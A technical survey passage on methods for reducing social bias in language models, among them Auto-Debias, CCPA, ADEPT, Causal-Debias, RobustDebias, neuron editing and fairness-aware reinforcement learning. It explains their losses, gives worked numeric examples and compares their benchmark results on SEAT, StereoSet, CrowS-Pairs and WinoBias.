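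In *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness* (2024), Liu, Afshari and colleagues varied these factors separately. They debiased BERT with CDA, then fine-tuned it on sets of 100 to 10,000 examples without female words, and on sets of 10,000 examples in which anywhere from none to all of the sentences contained female words. Fine-tuning on smaller sets brought back less bias. In their main experiments, the debiased model's StereoSet stereotype score rose from 53.20 to between 54.53 and 54.94, depending on the task. Li and colleagues measured about 60 for untreated BERT, so most of the reduction in bias appears to have survived on this test.

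Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a debiased model on biased data is unlikely to reduce its bias much further. Their StereoSet scores fit this conclusion, but some results on other tests do not. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the SEAT score of RoBERTa treated with Context-Debias fell from 1.09 to 0.26 after training on SST-2.

Fine-tuning a debiased model for a new task can also undo the debiasing. Liu and colleagues looked for this in BERT's attention heads. They changed "nurse" to "man" in prompts such as "The nurse is great, [blank]" and measured how much each head contributed to the resulting change in the probabilities of "he" and "she". The most influential heads differed between the original, debiased and fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning had altered the parts of the network that debiasing had changed.

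Their remedy, ProSocialTuning, penalizes changes to the heads in which debiasing had reduced bias:

loss = task loss + γ Σ wₕ ‖θₕ − θₕ*‖²

Here θₕ stands for the current parameters of head h and θₕ* for its parameters just after debiasing. The weight wₕ is larger for heads that matter more to the task, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. For occupation prediction with BERT, the bias score was 0.013 after ordinary fine-tuning of the debiased model and 0.003 with the penalty, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This supports the idea that forgetting plays a part. On the same task, though, the StereoSet score improved only from 54.78 to 54.67, so protecting the heads did little to reduce the bias in BERT's word predictions.

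The debiasing itself had already reduced accuracy. Untreated BERT predicted 72.2% of occupations correctly, and the debiased version predicted 66.8%. Liu and colleagues had run CDA for 150 epochs, and when they cut this to 25, accuracy recovered to 70.8%.

*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) found that bias in the fine-tuning set explained most of the variation in the final model's bias, while reducing bias before fine-tuning had limited effect. But cleaning the fine-tuning data is not a reliable fix either, because changing its associations altered the model's behaviour only occasionally, and only in models without pretraining.

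Gandhi and colleagues also blame the ordinary training objective. It minimizes the average loss, so a model can do well by following patterns that hold for the largest groups. They fine-tuned BERT on sentences about gender, race and religion and got a stereotype score of 59.15. When they added larger numbers of sentences about body type, age and ability, the score worsened to 63.93. Their method, RobustDebias, concentrates on the sentences with the largest losses within each group. Its scores were lower, but they also worsened, from 52.25 to 56.46, when the biases under test made up a smaller share of the data.

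### Debiasing during or after fine-tuning

Causal-Debias corrects the model while it learns the task. For the film review "proves once again he hasn't lost his touch", the program adds a version with "she" and "her" and gives it the same positive label. It also adds similar sentences from a collection of 183,060. The total loss is

L = L_task + τ L_invariant

where τ sets the strength of the correction. The second term is the average of the losses for the different groups plus their variance. If the loss were 0.2 for male versions and 0.6 for female ones, the average would be 0.4 and the variance 0.04. With a loss of 0.4 for both groups, the average would be the same but the variance would be zero, so training favours treating the groups alike.

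Causal-Debias had the lowest SEAT scores in all nine of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons, and its accuracy was close to that of the untreated models. Gandhi and colleagues' later test was less favourable, with a SEAT score of 0.38 for gender and an LMS about 9 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning. Causal-Debias also lacks the main attraction of Auto-Debias, because it needs an external corpus and a separate run for every task. Removing the corpus hurt debiasing more than any other change Zhou and colleagues tried.

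Debiasing could instead come after the model has learned its task, but Zhou and colleagues warn that the model may then forget the task. However, *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* reports that BiasUnlearn reduced bias in instruction-tuned models, which had already learned to follow requests, and left their performance close to the original.

Models that follow instructions well may not need new parameters to reduce bias. *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing* (2024) compared fine-tuning with debiasing through text in the prompt, and found that fine-tuning reduced task performance more when the two methods were matched for how much bias they removed. BERT cannot follow such instructions reliably, so the main choice for masked language models is still when to train.

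### An order for the checks

Debiasing can shrink the gap between groups by making a model less accurate for everyone. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, tested four debiasing methods on occupation prediction. One of them, Equality of Opportunity, reduced the typical gap between men and women from 15.65 to 11.98 percentage points. But the share of women whose occupation the model identified correctly fell from 80.58% to 73.35%, and the share of men from 78.70% to 71.41%. Zhu and colleagues propose that debiasing should substantially reduce the gap without worsening results for the group that started with the lower score.

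That check requires a finished system, so it comes last in the order below. Language ability comes first because it is quick to test and because a model that has lost language ability can look fair on every later test. From the fifth step on, the untreated model needs the same fine-tuning as the debiased one, with several runs of each.

| Step | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predict hidden words in ordinary text and measure StereoSet's LMS | A clear drop, especially towards 50: better bias scores may reflect guessing |
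| 2 | Fill blanks where gender determines the answer | The model no longer prefers "her" in "The woman finished [blank] shift": it has lost facts as well as stereotypes |
| 3 | Measure the JSD on readable prompts with new group words | It falls only on the training prompts: the correction is too narrow |
| 4 | Run SEAT, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and look at the separate tests within each | Scores pass the ideal or disagree: the bias may have reversed or moved elsewhere |
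| 5 | Fine-tune on the intended task and compare accuracy | The debiased model learns less well: it has lost useful information |
| 6 | Repeat the bias tests on the fine-tuned models | The debiased model is no fairer than the untreated one: the correction has not lasted |
| 7 | Compare the finished system's errors for each group | The gap shrinks only because one or both groups get worse results |

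## Other ways to find triggers, and other kinds of model

Auto-Debias can only build triggers from the words on its list. CCPA, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a trigger as a set of vectors instead. For generative models, which write text one token at a time, researchers have ranked words by how strongly each one suggests a social group, edited individual neurons, and trained models to treat matched prompts alike.

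### A trigger made of vectors

BERT converts every token into a vector before processing it, so a trigger can consist of vectors that don't correspond to real words. CCPA starts with 10,510 sentences from sources such as film reviews and Reddit posts, and pairs each one with a copy in which the group words are swapped, as in CDA. It then puts the same three, six or nine trainable vectors in front of both sentences.

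In the first stage, BERT's own parameters stay fixed. A small network generates the vectors, and training adjusts it to minimize

L₁ = cos(z, z′) + α D(z)

where z and z′ are BERT's vectors for the two sentences. Lowering the cosine similarity pushes the pair apart, so the trigger exaggerates whatever difference the group words make.

The easiest way to separate the sentences might be to distort them until they mean nothing. The second term, the Mahalanobis distance, discourages this:

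D(z) = √((z − S)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − S))

S represents the original sentences, presumably by their average vector, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much their vectors vary in each direction. Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated components with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Moving a sentence 2 units from the average in the first direction gives a distance of 1, while the same move in the second gives 4. The trigger can therefore move sentences more freely in directions where the original sentences vary more. The weight α is only 0.005.

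In the second stage, the trigger stays fixed and BERT's parameters change. A contrastive loss pulls the two sentences in each pair back together:

L₂ = −(1/n) Σᵢ log [exp(cos(zᵢ, zᵢ′)/τ) / ((1/n) Σⱼ exp(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ))]

Here n is the number of pairs in a batch and τ is a constant, set to 1. If a sentence has a similarity of 0.1 to the only other sentence in its batch, raising its similarity to its partner from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the loss from 0.05 to −0.25. The denominator penalizes BERT for making unrelated sentences alike. Training has to minimize the sum of this loss and the loss from BERT's original task of predicting hidden words, so the minus sign is needed, although the paper omits it.

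### Does the trigger help?

CCPA reduced BERT's average gender score on SEAT from 0.621 to 0.249, the lowest of the eight debiasing methods that Li and colleagues compared. The score fell from 0.883 to 0.152 for DistilBERT and from 0.797 to 0.421 for ELECTRA, which is trained differently. BERT's GLUE average fell only slightly, from 79.24 to 78.98. Not every SEAT test improved, however. BERT's score on test 6b, which covers career and family terms, moved further from zero, from 0.090 to −0.317.

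The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version of BERT | Gender SEAT | LMS | Stereotype score | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.621 | 84.17 | 60.28 | 57.86% |
| CCPA with three vectors | 0.249 | 84.44 | 56.61 | 51.57% |
| Without hidden-word training | 0.258 | 79.34 | 57.31 | 47.17% |
| Without the Mahalanobis term | 0.266 | 78.94 | 56.13 | 50.31% |
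| Without a trigger | 0.347 | 81.32 | 54.82 | 60.38% |
| CCPA with nine vectors | 0.174 | 82.62 | 54.80 | 49.06% |

Hidden-word training and the Mahalanobis term mainly protect language ability. Removing either one lowered the language modeling score (LMS) by about five points but hardly affected SEAT.

The evidence that the trigger helps is mixed. Contrastive and hidden-word training alone achieved about three quarters of the fall in SEAT. It also gave a better stereotype score than the version with a three-vector trigger, and a slightly better ICAT score (73.48 compared with 73.28). But on CrowS-Pairs, the version without a trigger did worse than untreated BERT, and the difference from full CCPA amounts to 14 of 159 pairs. Longer triggers reduced SEAT further but also lowered language ability somewhat.

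This tests a trigger's value more directly than anything in the Auto-Debias paper, but the ablations don't include random vectors. Any unfamiliar vectors in front of a sentence make training harder, so some of the benefit could come from added noise rather than from exposing bias.

### What is lost when a trigger cannot be read

Learning the trigger as vectors instead of words avoids the search through 2 million candidate prompts. Vectors can change by tiny amounts, so training can follow a gradient towards a better trigger. The method also keeps natural sentences after the trigger and needs no stereotype words.

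Because CCPA has no word list, it treats any difference between the paired sentences as something to remove, including the difference between "she gave birth" and "he gave birth". With Auto-Debias, a person can at least leave "pregnant" off the list.

A person also can't inspect a vector to see which stereotype it exposes. It could be exaggerating an association between women and housework, or just the grammatical difference between "he" and "she". A researcher could look up the closest word in BERT's vocabulary, but that word may not have the same effect. Researchers can't use the vectors to test another model for the same bias either, because each model learns its own word vectors.

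The prompts from Auto-Debias are also hard to interpret, but a researcher can at least remove words from them or test them on another model.

### Learned prompts that reduce bias

*ADEPT* learns vectors that reduce the difference between groups, whereas CCPA's vectors increase it during training. ADEPT's vectors stay in place when the model is used, and BERT's own parameters never change. For BERT-large, ADEPT trains 1.97 million parameters, compared with 335 million in the model itself.

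Its bias loss is a Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), but it compares distances between vectors instead of predictions for a blank. The program averages the vectors of male words into one vector and those of female words into another. For a group vector e(a) and the vector e(n) of a neutral word such as "engineer", it calculates

p(n | a) = exp(−‖e(a) − e(n)‖² / 2ρ²) / Σ exp(−‖e(a) − e(n′)‖² / 2ρ²)

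with the sum running over all the neutral words n′. Nearby words get high values. With ρ = 15, the setting in the paper, suppose the male vector is 10 units from "engineer" and 20 from "nurse", and the female vector is the other way round. The male distribution is then about 0.66 and 0.34, the female one is 0.34 and 0.66, and the JSD is about 0.05. Training brings the two groups' distances into line, while the second loss term preserves the model's other representations.

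The researchers also used the same losses to fine-tune the whole model:

| Measure | Original | Learned prompts | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT 6 (career, names) | 0.369 | 0.120 | 0.328 |
| SEAT 7 (math, terms) | 0.418 | −0.571 | −0.270 |
| SEAT 8 (science, terms) | −0.259 | 0.132 | −0.140 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 55.73% | 48.85% | 52.29% |
| StereoSet LMS, all topics | 84.16 | 83.88 | 84.42 |
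| StereoSet stereotype score, all topics | 58.24 | 55.44 | 57.70 |

Learned prompts did better than fine-tuning on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but fine-tuning had a slightly lower average on SEAT, 0.25 compared with 0.27. On the math test, the prompts reversed the association and made it stronger. The prompts' scores come from two versions, one trained for 500 steps (CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet) and one trained for ten epochs (SEAT).

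Keeping the parameters fixed makes the correction easy to undo and limits the damage debiasing can do. But the bias stays in the model, so anyone who uses BERT without the learned prompt gets the original behaviour.

### Ranking cue words in generative models

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for triggers by giving the model a possible stereotype word, called a cue, and having it predict the group, as in "The gender of this sensitive person is [blank]". Auto-Debias does the reverse, naming a group and comparing the model's predictions for stereotype words.

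GPT-4 helped them to draw up a list of candidate cues. The program puts each one into a set of templates, averages the predicted probabilities of the groups, and calculates the entropy:

H = −Σ p(d) ln p(d)

where the sum runs over the groups d. Low entropy means that the prediction is concentrated on one group. Suppose "sensitive" gives "female" a probability of 0.9 in one template and 0.7 in another. The average is 0.8, with 0.2 for "male", and the entropy is

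−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

If "tall" averages 0.55 for "male" and 0.45 for "female", its entropy is about 0.69, almost the maximum for two groups, so "sensitive" ranks higher as a cue. The top five gender adjectives for Meta's Llama-3.1 were "gentle", "nurturing", "sensitive", "soft" and "sweet".

These cues are much easier to interpret than the prompts from Auto-Debias, but low entropy doesn't always mean that a cue triggers a stereotype. If a model predicted "male" with a probability of 0.9 whatever the adjective, every adjective would have the same low entropy. The JSD avoids this problem because it compares predictions for different groups and ignores a tendency they share. Entropy can also be low for words with legitimate connections to particular religions, such as "evangelical", "monastic" and "apostle", which are among the top religious cues for Llama-3.1.

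### Editing neurons instead of retraining

Once Lin and colleagues have their cues, they look for the neurons most responsible for the biased predictions. They concentrate on the values that enter the model's final layer, which turns them into scores for tokens. For each neuron with value h, the program estimates

h × ∫₀¹ (∂B/∂h)(αh) dα

where B measures bias and α scales the neuron's value from zero to its normal level in 20 steps. The integral is the average effect of a small increase along the way. A neuron with a value of 2 and an average effect of 0.4 gets a score of 0.8.

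The forward version uses the inverse of the entropy as B. The backward version names the groups in the prompts and uses the JSD between the model's predictions for the cue words, a measure close to the one in Auto-Debias. Both versions then set the highest-scoring 10% to 40% of neurons to a constant such as −1 or 2, and the model needs no further training.

Auto-Debias was one of the baselines. The table gives the gender stereotype score on StereoSet, where the ideal is 50, and the gap on WinoBias, which tests whether a model resolves pronouns according to job stereotypes. The gap is the difference in percentage points between stereotyped and opposite answers, so the ideal is 0.

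| Model and test | Original | Auto-Debias | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, StereoSet | 77.34 | 79.69 | 68.75 | 69.84 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, WinoBias | 25.26 | 22.98 | 5.06 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, StereoSet | 82.40 | 80.00 | 69.60 | 67.46 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, WinoBias | 91.42 | 92.92 | 18.68 | 3.04 |
| Mistral 7B, StereoSet | 72.36 | 77.12 | 68.33 | 68.33 |
| Mistral 7B, WinoBias | 22.47 | 15.53 | 17.93 | 12.38 |

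Across the three models and four StereoSet topics, Auto-Debias brought the stereotype score closer to 50 in only 4 of 12 cases. Lin and colleagues do not describe how they adapted it, so this is weak evidence about how well prompt search can work on generative models. The form of the prompts shouldn't be an obstacle, because the blank comes at the end, where a generative model can fill it by predicting the next word. But the original method had word lists only for gender and race, while the StereoSet topics also include profession and religion.

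Choosing the right neurons mattered. Altering random neurons in Llama-3.1 instead gave a WinoBias gap of 25.65 with the forward settings and 19.70 with the backward ones. Choosing cues by entropy had a less consistent effect. Compared with taking the first word from each group of candidates, it reduced the WinoBias gap in four of six cases, left it unchanged in one and increased it in one. The largest reduction was for the backward version on Mistral, from 27.78 to 12.38. Selecting strong triggers can therefore help, but part of the method's success doesn't depend on it.

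Editing neurons, like fine-tuning, can damage a model's language ability. When the forward version set 40% of the neurons in Llama-3.1 to −2, the gender stereotype score fell to 46.15, but the LMS dropped from 100 to 71.09. Lin and colleagues chose milder settings by testing combinations on half of each benchmark. StereoSet's religion topic was too small to split, so its results come from the same examples they used to choose the settings.

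### Is fine-tuning impractical for large models?

Lin and colleagues justify editing neurons by arguing that methods such as Auto-Debias take so much time and computation that they have become increasingly impractical for large models. This argument is more convincing for the search than for the training. Auto-Debias took 20 hours on BERT in the test by Lan and colleagues, and the search presumably took up nearly all of that time. A model with 8 billion parameters is about 70 times as large as BERT, so if computing time grew in proportion to size, the same search would take about two months on the same card. A gradient-based search like the one in AutoPrompt would need far fewer predictions.

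Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to treat matched prompts alike. Each run took about 30 hours on three graphics cards with 96 GB of memory each. That is expensive for a small research group but ordinary for a company that already trains its own models, and the method changes a stage of training that such companies already do.

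That stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and a second program, the reward model, scores their quality. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Demir and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made answers more helpful but also increased the differences between demographic groups.

Their remedy uses pairs of prompts that differ only in gender or race, such as requests for savings advice from a black person and a white person. If μ and μ′ are the average rewards for the answers to the two prompts, the simplest version minimizes

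L = ½(μ − μ′)²

A difference in average reward could come from the reward model instead of the answers. In a separate test, the reward model scored identical answers higher when the prompt mentioned a man or a white person. The full method therefore swaps the group words in one set of answers and scores both sets under the same prompt. For example, suppose answers for a man average 6 under the male prompt and answers for a woman average 5 under the female prompt. The method changes the answers for a man to refer to a woman and scores them under the female prompt. If they also average 5, there is no gap under that prompt. The method makes the same comparison under the male prompt.

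Three language models judged the answers for unwarranted differences and gave this version the highest scores. It slowed the growth of bias during training but did not stop it. On DiscrimEval, which tests yes-or-no decisions about people, models trained this way still ended with a larger gap than the model had before reinforcement learning.

Demir and colleagues also tested a loss similar to the equalizing loss. It minimizes the JSD between the model's next-token predictions for the two prompts. The model trained with it did well on multiple-choice tests but worse in open-ended answers. When asked about the role of a "female change management executive", it made gender inclusion a central part of the job, but it did not do so for a male one. Yet the divergence between its predictions for the two prompts was only about 0.007.

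Small differences in token probabilities can add up over a long answer. If a prompt gave the model a 1% chance at each token of starting a remark about gender, a 300-token answer would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one, and everything after that remark could change too. So a loss that works for a single blank may be a poor measure of bias in a whole page of text.

The training prompts came from public datasets, and nobody searched for the ones that triggered the most bias. Language models built and reviewed the pairs, labeling 1,737 in which the answer should stay the same, 379 in which it should differ and 466 in which either would be reasonable. These labels deal with legitimate differences more directly than a list of stereotype words does. In a mixed training run, Demir and colleagues applied the correction only to pairs in which the answer should stay the same. According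 to the judges, the model kept its quality on questions that call for different answers, but it did worse than an ordinarily trained model on a multiple-choice test of the same ability.

These results weaken the claim that fine-tuning is impractical, at least for models of a few billion parameters. But they do not show that Auto-Debias would work at that size, because the training data, the loss and the kind of output all differ.

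### Training on the hardest sentences

RobustDebias, the method from Gandhi and colleagues that does without separate word lists, needs no prompt search either. It fine-tunes BERT to predict hidden group words, such as "dads" in a sentence about middle-aged dads. Instead of minimizing the average loss, it uses distributionally robust optimization, which concentrates on the groups or examples with the highest losses:

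min over θ of [max over g of average loss(g; θ)]

where θ stands for the model's parameters and g for a group of sentences.

RobustDebias uses a small network called an autoencoder to sort sentences into six groups according to BERT's vectors. This step gives extra weight to rare types of bias, so the method still needs a label for the type of bias in each sentence. It then averages the largest losses from each group, keeping up to six per group. Suppose one group has losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5, and another has 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Ordinary training would minimize the average of all six, 0.58. If the method kept only the largest loss from each group, the average would be 1.05, and training would concentrate on those two sentences.

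Auto-Debias and RobustDebias both focus on the cases a model handles worst. Auto-Debias chooses these cases once, before training, while RobustDebias chooses them again at every step, so they change with the model. RobustDebias also defines difficulty differently, counting a sentence as hard when BERT fails to predict the hidden word, whether or not a stereotype is the reason.

The new objective seems to account for much of the improvement. RoBERTa's stereotype score was 65.13 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences and 54.91 with RobustDebias. A version without the bias labels scored 55.18, so the labels added little in this comparison. A single RobustDebias model covers gender, race and religion, but for BERT its CrowS-Pairs score for race (56.67%) was the furthest from 50% of the five methods Gandhi and colleagues compared.

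RobustDebias provides little evidence about fine-tuning large models, because the experiments cover only BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ALBERT.

### Newer masked models

Nearly all the research on prompt search uses the same few models from 2018 to 2020. ModernBERT, released in 2024, updates BERT's design and can process much longer texts. A brief literature search found no study that applies prompt search to it. That search did not cover ModernBERT's successors or masked diffusion language models, so it is unclear whether anyone has tried the method on them. Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in many blanks over several steps.

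Auto-Debias should work on ModernBERT with few changes, since ModernBERT also predicts masked tokens. The word lists would need checking, because Auto-Debias can only compare single tokens, and a word that is one token for BERT may be several for another model.

Masked diffusion models would need a larger change to the search. Their predictions for one blank can depend on blanks they have already filled, so the search would not need General Phrase Debiaser's assumption that the words of a phrase are independent. But the JSD at the first step might not reflect the finished text, so the search would need to compare predictions at several steps or generate complete answers for every candidate prompt.
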